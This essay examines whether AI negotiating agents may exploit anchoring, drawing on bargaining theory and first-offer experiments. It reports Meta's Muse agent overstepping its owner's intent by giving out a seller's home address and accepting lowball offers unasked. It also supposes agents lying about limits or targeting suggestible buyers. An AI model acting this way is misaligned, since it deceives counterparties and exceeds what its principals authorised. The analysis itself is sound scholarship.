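# Should AI Negotiating Agents Be Allowed to Exploit Anchoring in Humans?

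## First offers, anchoring and AI agents that bargain

Haggling usually begins when one side names a price, and that first offer can pull the final price towards it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Both sides have usually been people, but one may now be a *negotiating agent*, an AI system that makes and answers offers for a person or firm without a human approving each one.

Suppose the owner of a used electric bicycle tells an AI agent to sell it for as much as it can and to refuse anything below $700. A buyer has seen a similar bicycle in a shop for $1,000 and will not pay more than that. The agent asks for $1,200. She offers $750, the agent comes down to $1,050, and after two more rounds they settle on $920.

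The 1,200 is the *first offer*, the first price or set of terms that either side names. It is also an *ambitious first offer*, because it is far better for the owner than the deal the owner expects to reach, perhaps around 850. The owner's 700 and the buyer's 1,000 are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. The *bargaining zone* is the range between the two, where a deal leaves both of them better off. The *surplus* is the total gain from a deal, here 300 dollars, and the price determines each side's share. At 920 the owner gets 220 dollars and the buyer gets 80, whereas at 850 each would have got 150. The higher price moves 70 dollars from the buyer to the owner without changing the surplus.

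The buyer might also have read "1,200", decided that the seller was not serious, and closed the app. That would have been an *impasse*, a negotiation that ends without a deal, and the whole 300 would have been lost, including the owner's share. So an ambitious first offer is risky for the side that makes it, at least when the other side can shop elsewhere.

Neither side in this sale knows the other's reservation price, which gives them a reason to haggle. Buyers often ask for the seller's directly. *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) lists "What's the lowest you'll take?" among the questions that sellers on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods, get all the time.

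The bicycle sale is hypothetical, but AI agents have begun to make sales like it. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that users can have "negotiate on their behalf", in the company's words (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Later that month a man named Usman agreed with Muse on a price for a keyboard that Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed on Marketplace. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, says that Usman believed throughout that he was writing to Robb, and that Robb did not know the conversation was taking place. The case drew attention because Muse gave out Robb's home address. Robb also complained that Muse had accepted lowball offers without asking him, a smaller complaint but one more relevant to bargaining.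 Nothing in the reports suggests that Muse tried to anchor anyone.

Many people could eventually be on the other end of such conversations. Meta (2026) reports more than 3.5 million new Marketplace listings a day in the United States and Canada, and has offered sellers AI-written replies to buyers since March 2026.

### Anchoring and how to measure it

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, numbered from 0 to 100, in front of their subjects. They had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. Each subject first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who had seen a 10 and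 45 per cent among people who had seen a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

*Anchoring* is the effect of a previously seen number, the *anchor*, on a later judgment, beyond what the information in that number justifies. As far as the subjects could tell, the anchor here came from chance, so it carried no information about the United Nations, and the full gap of 20 points counts as anchoring.

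The last part of that definition is hard to apply when the number is an asking price. The bicycle's owner knows things the buyer does not, such as how well the battery holds up, so a high price may be a sign of good condition. Suppose the buyer first thought the bicycle was worth $800, and a perfectly sensible person would raise that estimate to $850 on hearing an asking price of $1,200. If she raises hers to $900, then $50 of the increase is learning and $50 is anchoring. Anchoring is much harder to prove in a market than in the wheel experiment because nobody watching a real sale can observe the $850 figure.

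Researchers compare the strength of anchoring across questions with the *anchoring index*:

anchoring index = (median answer of the high-anchor group − median answer of the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 20 ÷ 55, which is about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors made no difference, and 1 would mean that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did.

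The measure comes from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995), which also addressed a weakness of the wheel experiment. The two medians alone do not show what people would have guessed without the wheel, or whether the 65 pulled answers up, the 10 pulled them down, or both. Jacowitz and Kahneman first put their questions to a separate calibration group that saw no anchors. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, which made the anchors about equally extreme across questions and let the researchers pool the results. One of their questions, also described in *What have I just done?*, was about the length of the Mississippi. People who first considered whether the river was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles gave larger estimates than people who first considered 70 miles, even though 70 miles is absurdly short for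 the river.

The 0.36 is not a reliable guide to how a real buyer would respond to the bicycle's price. At that rate, raising the first offer from 900 to 1,200 dollars would raise her estimate of its worth by about 110 dollars, but she can look up other listings and make a counteroffer. A few later experiments also failed to reproduce the effect when people put money values on goods after seeing an openly random number. The wheel experiment shows that an irrelevant number can move an estimate, but measuring how far an opening price moves a deal requires experiments in which people actually bargain.

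### Four kinds of opening

People who argue about whether an agent may "exploit anchoring" often have different messages in mind. At least four are worth telling apart.

The agent can make an ambitious offer without saying anything false. "I want 1,200" is true if the owner would like 1,200, as most owners would. It makes no claim about the market and does not rule out taking less. Anyone who has haggled knows that the figure is a starting point, but it may still anchor the buyer, whether or not she knows this.

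The agent can instead make a false statement about value or a former price. It might say "these sell for 1,400 used" when they sell for 900, or "reduced from 1,500" when nobody listed the bicycle at that price. A stated former, usual or market price that makes an offer look cheap is a *reference price*. A false one can influence the buyer's judgment as the bare 1,200 does, and it also gives her a bad reason to trust the number. She can sometimes catch it with a search. A language model may also invent a market price when neither the owner nor the developer wanted it to.

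An agent can also lie about the seller's limit or alternatives. "The owner can't go below 1,000" is a lie if the instructions say 700, and so is "someone else is coming at six with 1,050" if no such person exists. The buyer can't look up either fact, because both are private. But the lie may be easier to prove against an agent than against a person. A human seller's limit is in the seller's head and can change during the conversation, whereas an agent's limit may be written in its instructions as a number. Meta promises a record of every action Muse takes, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). Such a record, together with the owner's instructions, could show whether the agent told the truth about its limit, if someone other than the owner can read it.

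A *personalised anchor* is a first offer set for one person using data about what that person will pay or how easily they are swayed. The agent can ask one buyer for 1,200 and another for 1,450 without saying anything false to either. The two kinds of data raise different concerns. Sellers commonly use estimates of what people will pay for price discrimination, as shops do with student discounts, but an estimate of how easily someone is swayed is useful only for finding the people on whom an anchor works best.

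Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites evidence about the first sort from a field experiment by Dubé and Misra. They estimated that personalised prices raise a firm's expected profit by 19 per cent over the best single price and cut consumers' total surplus by 23 per cent, although more than 60 per cent of consumers got a price below that single price. Anyone who objects to personalisation therefore has to say whether the objection rests on the loss to consumers as a group or on what individual consumers paid. The result concerns prices fitted to willingness to pay, so it does not show what would happen if an agent chose its opening figure by how suggestible the buyer seemed.

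One message can combine several of these. For example, "Usually 1,500, yours for 1,200" may contain a false former price and two figures chosen for this particular buyer.

### Who bargains with whom

An opening offer also raises different concerns depending on who is on each side. The most familiar is a firm's agent facing a consumer. A car dealer's agent may hold the same negotiation thousands of times and can learn which opening brings in the most money, while the customer buys a car every few years. The agent may also know more because, as Xie points out, it can combine a customer's own traces with data on the wider population. The hope of selling to the same person again may hold a firm back. Xie cites an experiment by Anderson and Simester with customers who had recently paid more for an item that the firm later discounted. Showing them deeper discounts reduced their later orders by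 14.8 per cent over 28 months. But that restraint depends on customers finding out what others pay, and it is weak in a one-off sale.

Consumers can have agents too, and then a person may be on the selling side. Revell (2026), in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, reports that Meta's pitch for Muse includes selling a car and lowering a bill. If Muse opens by asking a phone company to halve the bill, the human who reads the message is probably an employee with a script and a fixed limit on discounts, and the company's money is at stake. If a consumer's agent offers a pensioner 2,000 for a car worth 5,000, the pensioner has no script and risks their own money. The Toronto keyboard was also a private sale, but there the agent was selling and the human was buying.

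The third pairing, a firm's agent and a small supplier, gets less attention. A supermarket chain's agent might open yearly talks with a jam maker at 20 per cent below last year's price. Much of consumer protection law doesn't cover the jam maker because it is a business, yet it may depend on the chain for most of its income. If the talks failed, the chain would lose a line of jam, while the jam maker could go out of business. Xie notes that a purchasing organisation can delegate the whole job to such an agent, from finding suppliers to accepting a deal, within a spending cap. The cap then serves as the agent's reservation price.

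When both sides use agents, no person reads the offers, so the question of exploiting a human bias mostly no longer applies, though a human still pays the agreed price.

### What "allowed" can mean

A marketplace's terms of use may forbid a tactic that the law permits, and a developer may train or configure its agent not to use a tactic that the marketplace permits. A tactic that all three permit may still be a wrong way to treat another person. The consequences also differ, since a court can order damages, a marketplace can close an account, and a developer can change the software for every user at once.

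The keyboard sale shows how easily an agent can stay within its settings and still do things its owner never meant to permit. Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, but he thought Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, Arntz (2026) warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to commit its user. Meta both developed the agent and owned the marketplace, so one company set the rules for both. An agent from one company that bargains on another company's site would be subject to both companies' rules.

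The permissions in this story also protect only the user. Constantin describes a system called Sentinel, which lets Muse carry out low-risk tasks but makes it ask before doing anything consequential. Such checks guard the user's data and money. A first offer of 1,200 for a bicycle puts neither at risk, so there is no obvious reason for such a check to block it, and the buyer has no settings to adjust.

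The ethical sense of "allowed" is the only one in which the buyer's interests always count, whatever the rules are. It is also the least settled, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Another ethical question is how much blame an owner deserves for a misleading message if they asked the agent for a good price and never saw what it wrote.

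## What an extreme first offer does in theory

If the bicycle buyer were perfectly rational and knew the lowest price the owner would accept, an opening offer of 1,200 would not make her pay more. Economists' standard model of haggling shows why, and it provides a baseline for judging how much anchoring affects the price.

### When both sides know everything

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two people who take turns proposing how to split a surplus. Whoever receives a proposal either accepts it or refuses and makes the next one. They can go on for ever, but delay reduces what each gains. Suppose both know that the owner will accept as little as $700 and the buyer will pay up to $1,000, and that each round of delay cuts each side's eventual gain by 10 per cent.

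Let x be the share of the surplus that the person making an offer can keep. The other person could refuse, make the next offer and keep x then, which is worth 0.9x now. So the proposer has to offer 0.9x and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − 0.9x, so x = 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.53

The owner therefore asks for $858, and the buyer accepts at once, which gives the owner about $158 of the $300. More generally, if the first and second movers keep fractions d1 and d2 of their gains after each round of delay, the first mover's share is (1 − d2) ÷ (1 − d1d2).

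If the owner instead asks for $1,200, the buyer refuses and offers $842, which the owner accepts. The buyer gains $158 a round late, which is worth $142 to her now, the same as if she had paid $858 at the start. The owner's extreme first offer leaves the buyer no worse off but reduces the owner's own gain by $30, from $158 to $128.

An extreme first offer has no lasting effect because, as *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains, nothing binds either side to its earlier offers. The buyer can dismiss the owner's threat to hold out for $1,200 as "mere bombast" unless the owner would do better by carrying it out. If a round takes ten seconds in a chat window, even the $30 and the advantage of going first nearly disappear, and the price approaches $850.

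Patience matters much more in this model than the opening figure. If each side pays a fixed sum per round and the side that opens pays less, it gets the entire surplus. Real bargains are not that lopsided, but a negotiating agent can send another message for almost nothing, while the person it is bargaining with loses part of an evening. The agent would have that advantage even over a buyer with no biases, so a good result for the agent does not prove that it exploited anchoring.

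A better price elsewhere protects the buyer only if it would leave her better off than the current deal. A similar bicycle at $900 would save her $100, less than the $142 she saves anyway, so it would not change the deal. One at $820 would lead the owner to match that price.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In most sales neither side knows the other's limit, so even perfectly rational people gain by exaggerating. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes a simple case, converted here to dollars. A seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. Both name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the most efficient equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of the cost plus $250, and the buyer bids two-thirds of the value plus $83.

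A seller with a cost of 300 thus asks for 450, and a buyer with a value of 500 bids about 417. They don't trade, although a deal would have made them 200 better off in total. Over all possible pairs, private information destroys 16 per cent of the gains from trade, and no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure could do better in this example. Some inflated asking prices and failed deals are therefore to be expected even without anchoring. Competition reduces both. In a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, doubling the number on each side roughly halves the exaggeration.

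An exaggerated price can still be informative. Anyone who knew the seller's rule could work out from a price of 450 that the cost was 300. The price may also reflect the item's condition, as with the bicycle's battery. But an offer carries no information if the seller would have named the same figure in every case. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests that AI agents can make both kinds of offer. In its simulated supply-chain negotiation, buyers' opening offers revealed their private information, while sellers opened near an average figure.

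### How much should the buyer move?

The earlier bicycle example assumed that a sensible buyer would raise her estimate from 800 to 850 dollars after hearing the asking price. She could calculate such an estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

Take an invented sale of a second-hand camera. The buyer thinks it is worth $800 to her, with a standard deviation of 100, which means roughly that she is two-thirds sure the right figure lies between 700 and 900. She treats the asking price as a noisy signal of the camera's worth, with an error of 300. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the weight she should give the offer is:

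weight = 100² ÷ (100² + 300²) = 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1

The seller asks for $1,200, which is $400 above the buyer's estimate of $800. The buyer should raise her estimate by a tenth of the gap, to $840. Suppose she raises it by three tenths instead, to $920. Anchoring adds the extra $80, and this makes exploitation measurable, since an agent exploits anchoring to the extent that it profits from that $80.

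Whether she should move to 840 depends on what she knows about sellers. If asking prices usually run 200 above an item's worth, she should treat 1,200 as a sign that the camera is worth 1,000 and move only to 820. If she knows that this agent asks 1,200 for every such camera, whatever its condition, she shouldn't move at all. If the agent does this but she has no way of knowing, moving to 840 is a reasonable mistake. Telling her how the agent sets its prices should correct those 40 dollars, but it might not correct the other 80.

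Nobody can observe how closely a human seller's asking price follows the item's quality, but this is easier to check with an agent. A tester could have the same agent sell a hundred cameras in different condition and see how much its first offer changes. The buyer's side of the calculation is harder, because it requires her estimate before she saw the price and a defensible figure for how uncertain she was.

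Even if she believes the camera is worth $920, she may still get it for $750. But if she pays $900, she has paid $60 more than she would think it was worth to her on a sensible reading of the evidence, and without the anchor she should have walked away. Anchoring can therefore lead to a purchase that leaves the buyer worse off than if she had bought nothing, as well as shift surplus from one side to the other. This is less of a danger when she knows exactly what the item is worth to her, since the offer can then affect only her beliefs about the seller.

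### Why people might move too far

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for that extra movement, and they disagree about whether the recipient makes a mistake.

The oldest explanation is *insufficient adjustment*, which Tversky and Kahneman gave in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. The camera buyer starts at 1,200, sees that it is too high, and works down until she reaches a figure that seems plausible. She finds a range of figures plausible and stops near the top of it, whereas an opening offer of 500 would have left her near the bottom. On this account, anchors should influence people less if they know the market, because their plausible range is narrower, or if they make more effort.

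Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue that stopping adjustment early may be a good use of limited time. In two experiments, their subjects adjusted less when taking time was penalized and more when errors were penalized, as someone balancing speed against accuracy would. Even if the argument is right, it does not excuse the seller, because a habit that serves people well when they start from their own figures can serve them badly when the starting figure comes from someone who wants them to end up high. A seller who also sets a ten-minute deadline makes time scarcer, so the same anchor should have a larger effect.

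The *selective accessibility* account attributes the error to what the buyer remembers. After seeing the price, she considers whether the camera might really be worth 1,200. People who test an idea tend to look for facts that fit it, so she thinks of the sharp lens and the barely used battery. When she then forms her own estimate, she recalls those facts more easily than the scratched casing. *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* supported this account with three studies and treats anchoring as a form of priming, in which recently used information is easier to recall. Every fact she recalls may be true, but she mistakes a one-sided selection for a balanced one, so deliberately thinking about the camera's faults ought to help.

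On a rival view, called *scale distortion*, the anchor changes how she uses dollar figures but not her opinion of the camera. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes evidence for this view, in which estimating a raccoon's weight in pounds affected people's later estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but rating the raccoon on a seven-point scale did not. If this happens in a sale, the buyer offers more money without thinking any better of the camera.

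People may also follow the ordinary rules of conversation. *Anchoring Revisited* explains that subjects in an experiment may assume the experimenter is being cooperative and has mentioned a number close to the answer. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a seller has a motive to name a number that is too high. In the camera example, a buyer who trusts the seller in the same way gives the seller's number too much weight.

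The remaining account concerns what the offer suggests about the seller. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, point out that an ambitious first offer can signal power and confidence. The buyer may infer that the seller has other buyers and doesn't need this deal, and so make a higher counteroffer without changing her view of the item. This should happen only when she is unsure about the seller's alternatives. Her inference is not an error if sellers who open high do tend to have more alternatives. But an agent set to open high for every owner breaks that link, and a buyer who interprets its offers as she would a person's will overestimate the strength of the owner's position.

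More time, a list of the item's faults, or information about the seller might protect people, depending on which of these accounts is right. That question is far from settled. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* disputes the oldest account, for example, while *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* defends two of them together.

### Private gain and joint loss

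According to Petrowsky and colleagues, an extreme first offer can lead to an impasse because the recipient may feel insulted, decide that the other side is unreasonable, or conclude that the price will never become acceptable. A seller may find this risk worth taking even when it is bad for the two sides combined.

In this invented example, an item costs the seller $600 and is worth $1,000 to the buyer, so a deal creates $400 of surplus.

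| | Moderate opening | Ambitious opening |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 90% | 75% |
| Price when they do | $800 | $860 |
| Seller's expected gain | 0.90 × 200 = $180 | 0.75 × 260 = $195 |
| Buyer's expected gain | 0.90 × 200 = $180 | 0.75 × 140 = $105 |
| Total | $360 | $300 |

The seller gains 15 dollars by opening high and the buyer loses 75. Of the buyer's loss, 45 dollars goes to the seller through the higher price. The other 30 comes from deals that no longer happen, and nobody receives it. The seller also loses 30 dollars on those deals, but the 45 more than covers it. Opening high leaves the seller better off as long as more than about 69 per cent of negotiations succeed. At 70 per cent, the seller would be 2 dollars better off and the pair 80 dollars worse off.

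An agent told only to maximise its owner's profit would therefore choose the ambitious opening. But the example assumes that a failed deal is a complete loss. If the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere and the seller soon finds another buyer, their joint loss is mostly wasted time.

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, builds a model on this trade-off. Each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. Two similar players split the surplus equally, but if one is more risk-averse, that player gets less. This puts most consumers at a disadvantage because they can't spread the risk over many sales as a dealer can.

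*Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which more aggressive opening offers led to more disagreements, but also to better terms when the parties did agree. However, in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found that when AI agents bargained with each other, opening high and then conceding gradually was associated with both the largest share of the surplus and the most deals.

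### Haggling as price discrimination

*Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) explains how a seller who faces many buyers, rather than one, can charge them different prices by opening high and conceding later. Keen buyers take the first price because they don't want to risk losing the item, while the others hold out for a lower one.

Riley and Zeckhauser prove that opening high and coming down later is a bad plan for a seller who can make a binding commitment to a fixed price. Suppose an item costs the seller $600, and half of all buyers are keen and value it at $1,000, while the other half value it at $700. Buyers know that if they refuse the first offer, there is a 50 per cent chance of a second offer at $700. A keen buyer therefore has an even chance of saving $300 by waiting, so she will pay at most $850 straight away. The seller makes $250 on each keen buyer and an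 average of $50 on each of the others, which averages $150 per buyer. A take-it-or-leave-it price just under $1,000 would sell only to the keen buyers, but would make almost $200 per buyer. If fewer than a quarter of buyers were keen, a flat price of $700 would be best. Whatever the share of keen buyers, haggling in this example never beats the better of the two flat prices, because the hope of a discount makes keen buyers refuse prices they would otherwise have paid.

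The proof assumes that buyers believe the price is final, and it is hard to convince them of that. Riley and Zeckhauser acknowledge in a footnote that a seller would do even better by claiming the price is fixed and then lowering it whenever a sale was about to fall through, if the seller could get away with it. They suggest that antique shops do something like this by giving discounts to sophisticated buyers. Their model also leaves out differences in the value of buyers' time and assumes that all buyers are rational. If a high opening offer makes people think better of the goods, haggling may pay after all.

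Without those assumptions, the people who pay most may not be the ones who value the item most. *Online Haggling at a Name-Your-Own-Price Retailer* models a shop where customers can raise a rejected bid if they make the effort, and the customers most willing to haggle pay less. Bergemann and colleagues likewise describe buyers who pay different prices according to their "strategic resistance". Resistance depends on things like free time, experience, a taste for argument and perhaps how strongly a person anchors. A nurse coming off a night shift may pay more for a camera than a retired dealer who wants it more and has twice the money.

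An agent needs no personal data to produce this result. It could ask every buyer for $1,100 and lower the price by $50 after each refusal, to a minimum of $800. Of two buyers who would both pay up to $1,000, one who accepts after three refusals would pay $950 and one who refuses six times would pay $800. A ban on personalised anchors would not affect this agent, because it makes everyone the same first offer.

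## Experiments on first offers between people

Most of what researchers know about first offers comes from experiments in which two people, often students, bargain over an invented sale. The best known are in *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001). Pairs of MBA students bargained over a price, in one task the price of a pharmaceutical plant, with either the buyer or the seller making the first offer. In all three experiments, buyers and sellers both got better prices when they made the first offer, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. In round numbers, a first offer of $30 million for the plant might lead to a price of $25 million, and a first offer of $15 million to a price of $20 million.

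Researchers usually report such results as an *effect size g*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Petrowsky and colleagues later calculated an effect of 1.25 for going first in the first experiment, which would mean the average first mover did better than almost nine in ten second movers.

Galinsky and Mussweiler also tested ways for recipients to resist the influence of a first offer. When recipients thought about the other side's alternatives to the deal, the advantage of going first shrank to 0.28. In the second experiment, thinking about the other side's reservation price reduced the advantage from 1.47 to 0.48. In the third, the advantage was 0.28 when recipients focused on their own target price, but 1.09 when they focused on their own alternatives.

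If that holds generally, keeping in mind the $1,000 bicycle in the shop gives a bicycle buyer little protection, and she would do better to decide beforehand to aim for $750. This fits the selective accessibility account, because a target gives her something to think about that is inconsistent with the seller's number. But the first experiment has a simpler possible explanation. A buyer who considers whether the seller has anyone else to sell to learns how far the seller is likely to come down, which would help her even if nobody ever anchored. The experiments were also small, with 16 to 20 pairs in each condition. With groups that size, a measured advantage of 0.28 is compatible with no advantage or with one of about 0.9.

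### Professionals anchor too

In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked estate agents and students to look round a house and value it, giving different people different listing prices. Both groups' valuations followed the listing price. Many of the agents seem not to have noticed this effect. According to the New Zealand finance site interest.co.nz, which describes what appears to be the same study, 81 per cent of the agents and 63 per cent of the amateurs said the listing price had not affected them.

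More recently, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reported an anchoring index of 67 per cent among professional estate agents, nearly twice the figure for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. A listing price carries some information about a property's value, while a number from the wheel carries none, so the higher index doesn't mean the agents were twice as irrational.

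Two decades ago, Orr and Guthrie made the first attempt to pool the bargaining experiments, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*. Across 16 articles, they found an average correlation of 0.497 between the opening figure and the outcome, and every result they pooled was at least 0.30. The correlation was 0.38 when recipients knew something about the other side's position and 0.54 when they had little to go on except the opening figure.

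They also report a lower correlation for people with professional experience (0.37) than for novices (0.51). This difference deserves little weight because their table lists only two studies of experienced negotiators, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.39, and no average of those two could be as low as 0.37.

Orr and Guthrie interpret their main result, a correlation, to mean that each extra dollar in the opening offer goes with about fifty cents more in the final price. That is a mistake, because a correlation measures how closely the final price follows the opening offer, not how many cents it moves. In one of their own examples, people on management courses bargained over a used truck after the buyer had received a tip about what another customer would pay for it. The trucks sold for $18,110 on average when the tip was $15,000, and for $19,733 when it was $20,000. The correlation was 0.78,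 but each extra dollar in the tip added only about 32 cents to the price. The tip was also more like a claim about a rival buyer than an opening offer, and even an unbiased buyer would have responded to it.

### Ninety studies

The synthesis by Petrowsky and colleagues is much larger, with 374 effects from 90 studies and 16,334 participants. They included only first offers made in a negotiation or a negotiation scenario, and left out random numbers and estimates from third parties. They also looked at failed deals and at *subjective value*, meaning the recipient's satisfaction with the outcome, the process and the other party.

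In the table below, a positive number means the side that made the first offer, or a more ambitious first offer, did better. A negative number means more impasses or a less satisfied recipient. The last column gives estimates only from the statistical methods that found signs of publication bias and could correct for it.

| What the studies compared | Studies | Average g | Range of 80% of true effects | Corrected estimates |
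|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price: first mover against second mover | 28 | 0.42 | −0.32 to 1.16 | −0.13, −0.03, 0.10, 0.32 |
| Price: ambitious against moderate first offer | 38 | 1.14 | −0.12 to 2.40 | 0.32, 0.56 |
| Price: correlation with size of first offer | 34 | 1.56 (r = 0.62) | 0.29 to 2.83 | 0.82, 1.44 |
| Impasses | 7 | −0.42 | −0.83 to −0.01 | none needed |
| Recipient's subjective value | 15 | −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 | −0.34 |

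The comparison of ambitious with moderate offers is the most useful for judging an agent's opening price, because the experimenters assigned the offers and so know what caused the difference. The correlation comes from negotiators who chose their own offers. A confident person may both open high and hold out longer, and holding out could raise the price even if the high opening had no effect.

The figure of 1.14 is still hard to apply to any particular sale because it depends on how far apart the experimenters set the two offers. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that opening at $1,100 rather than $1,000 would produce a g of about 0.45, with larger effects for larger gaps. In studies that ended with a counteroffer, they counted it as the outcome, and some of those effects are very large. In one experiment by Leib and colleagues, which used written scenarios, counteroffers differed by about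 14 standard deviations between people who saw an opening of $349,800 and people who saw one of $149,800. Much of that difference must be ordinary good sense, since buyers have no reason to offer $200,000 for something on sale at $149,800. Petrowsky and colleagues found no significant difference, however, between the average effects on counteroffers and on final prices.

### Correcting for unpublished studies

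Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so the average effect in published studies tends to be too large. Petrowsky and colleagues used seven methods to detect this bias. A selection model, for example, estimates how much more likely significant results were to be published and adjusts the average to correct for it. Another method, PET-PEESE, checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, because small studies with weak results are the most likely to go unpublished. It then extrapolates to the effect expected in a study so large that chance would play no part.

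The advantage of going first mostly disappears after correction for publication bias. The estimate is −0.03 with the selection model, −0.13 with PET-PEESE, and 0.10 with a Bayesian average of 36 models. Only one method leaves a clear advantage, of 0.32, and Petrowsky and colleagues warn that that method can be unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

The effect of an ambitious offer holds up better after correction for publication bias, but its size is uncertain. The estimate falls from 1.14 to 0.56 in the Bayesian average, with an interval that just includes zero, and to 0.32 under PET-PEESE, where the same warning about reliability applies. The selection model showed no bias here, so its estimate remains 1.14. My reading of the evidence relies heavily on the new preregistered experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, described below, in which higher openings again raised counteroffers.

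Correcting for publication bias barely changes the estimates for the two harms, impasses and lower subjective value (how satisfied negotiators are). The estimate for subjective value goes from −0.40 to −0.34 under one method, and no method adjusts the figure for impasses. The impasse result is only weak reassurance, because a test for missing studies can't detect much with only seven studies. Still, bias might be smaller for these outcomes because most of the researchers set out to show an effect on price. An unremarkable result on impasses or satisfaction was therefore less likely to keep a paper from being published.

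### Go first and go high?

Negotiation teachers have long turned the early experiments into advice. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* tells readers that a first offer will anchor the negotiation in their favour, except when the other side knows more. Orr and Guthrie go further, suggesting that negotiators may gain by opening with "even positions that they cannot possibly justify", particularly against someone inexperienced who knows little about the item's value.

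The corrected estimates suggest that a high first offer probably raises the price when there is a deal, but that going first may give no advantage on average. Some large experiments even suggest that going first hurts. In Cotter and Henley (2008), more than 300 people took part in each of ten successive negotiations. First movers did slightly better in the first negotiation and slightly worse in each of the other nine.

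*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from all kinds of judgments, found an average g of 0.825 for anchoring, which stayed large after correction for selective publishing. The average advantage of going first is probably smaller because people who go first often waste the chance. A seller who underestimates what the buyer would pay can open below the figure the buyer was about to offer. Studies of who goes first also mix timid first offers with bold ones, which pulls the average down. A firm's agent with good data on past sales should underestimate buyers less often, so the average for human first movers may understate what the agent could get.

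Such an agent might do better still by letting the person make the first offer. In *When your anchor sinks your boat*, Maaravi and Levy (2017) studied negotiations in which one side had perfect background information and the other had none, and found that each side did better when the other made the first offer. An agent that knows the market could ask a pensioner what they want for their car and accept at once if the answer is far too low, which no rule about ambitious first offers would prevent.

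In *Beyond the First Offer*, Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting (2023) had 212 people bargain online by exchanging only offers. Counteroffers also pulled the final price towards themselves, though less strongly than first offers. So the bicycle buyer who answers 1,200 with 600 rather than 900 offsets some of the first offer's effect. But more aggressive counteroffers left both negotiators less satisfied, and not everyone is willing to be rude enough to make them.

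An extreme opening offer can also affect how people judge a later concession. In an experiment that Orr and Guthrie describe, students imagined a dispute with a car seller over a defective vehicle and considered a final settlement offer of $12,000. They were more likely to accept it if the seller had started at $2,000 than if the seller had started at $10,000. The same $12,000 looked generous after such a low opening.

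### What a high opening costs

Under a standard conversion, Petrowsky and colleagues' figure for impasses, −0.42, corresponds to roughly double the odds of failure after an ambitious opening. If 10 per cent of negotiations fail after a moderate opening, about 19 per cent would fail after an ambitious one, though the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 29 per cent.

In the earlier invented sale, the seller's cost was $600 and the item was worth $1,000 to the buyer. A high opening raised the price by $60, and a quarter of negotiations failed. If 19 per cent failed instead, the seller would expect to make $210 by opening high, against $180 with a moderate opening, while the buyer's expected gain would drop from $180 to $113. Even at 29 per cent, the seller would come out slightly ahead. The $60 is made up, and a smaller rise in price would change the answer. But if a high opening raises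 prices by close to that much, the risk of losing the sale won't stop a profit-seeking agent from using one.

The experiments may miss some lost deals, because they put people in a room together and tell them to bargain, whereas a real buyer can see a price and never contact the seller. Lipp and colleagues cite research in which an aggressive opening price discouraged people from starting a negotiation. They also cite a study of classified advertisements in which sellers who received higher first bids more often volunteered an item's defects. A buyer's agent that opens very low may therefore lose goodwill and learn less about an item's defects.

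Failed deals also distort the price results because they have no price. Suppose ten buyers would each settle at $750 and ten others at $900, whatever the seller's first offer. A moderate opening leads to 20 deals at an average of $825. If a high opening drives away five of the $750 buyers, the average rises to $850, even though no buyer pays more. Laboratory experiments reduce this problem by giving every buyer the same limit, but many earlier studies left impasses out of their analysis.

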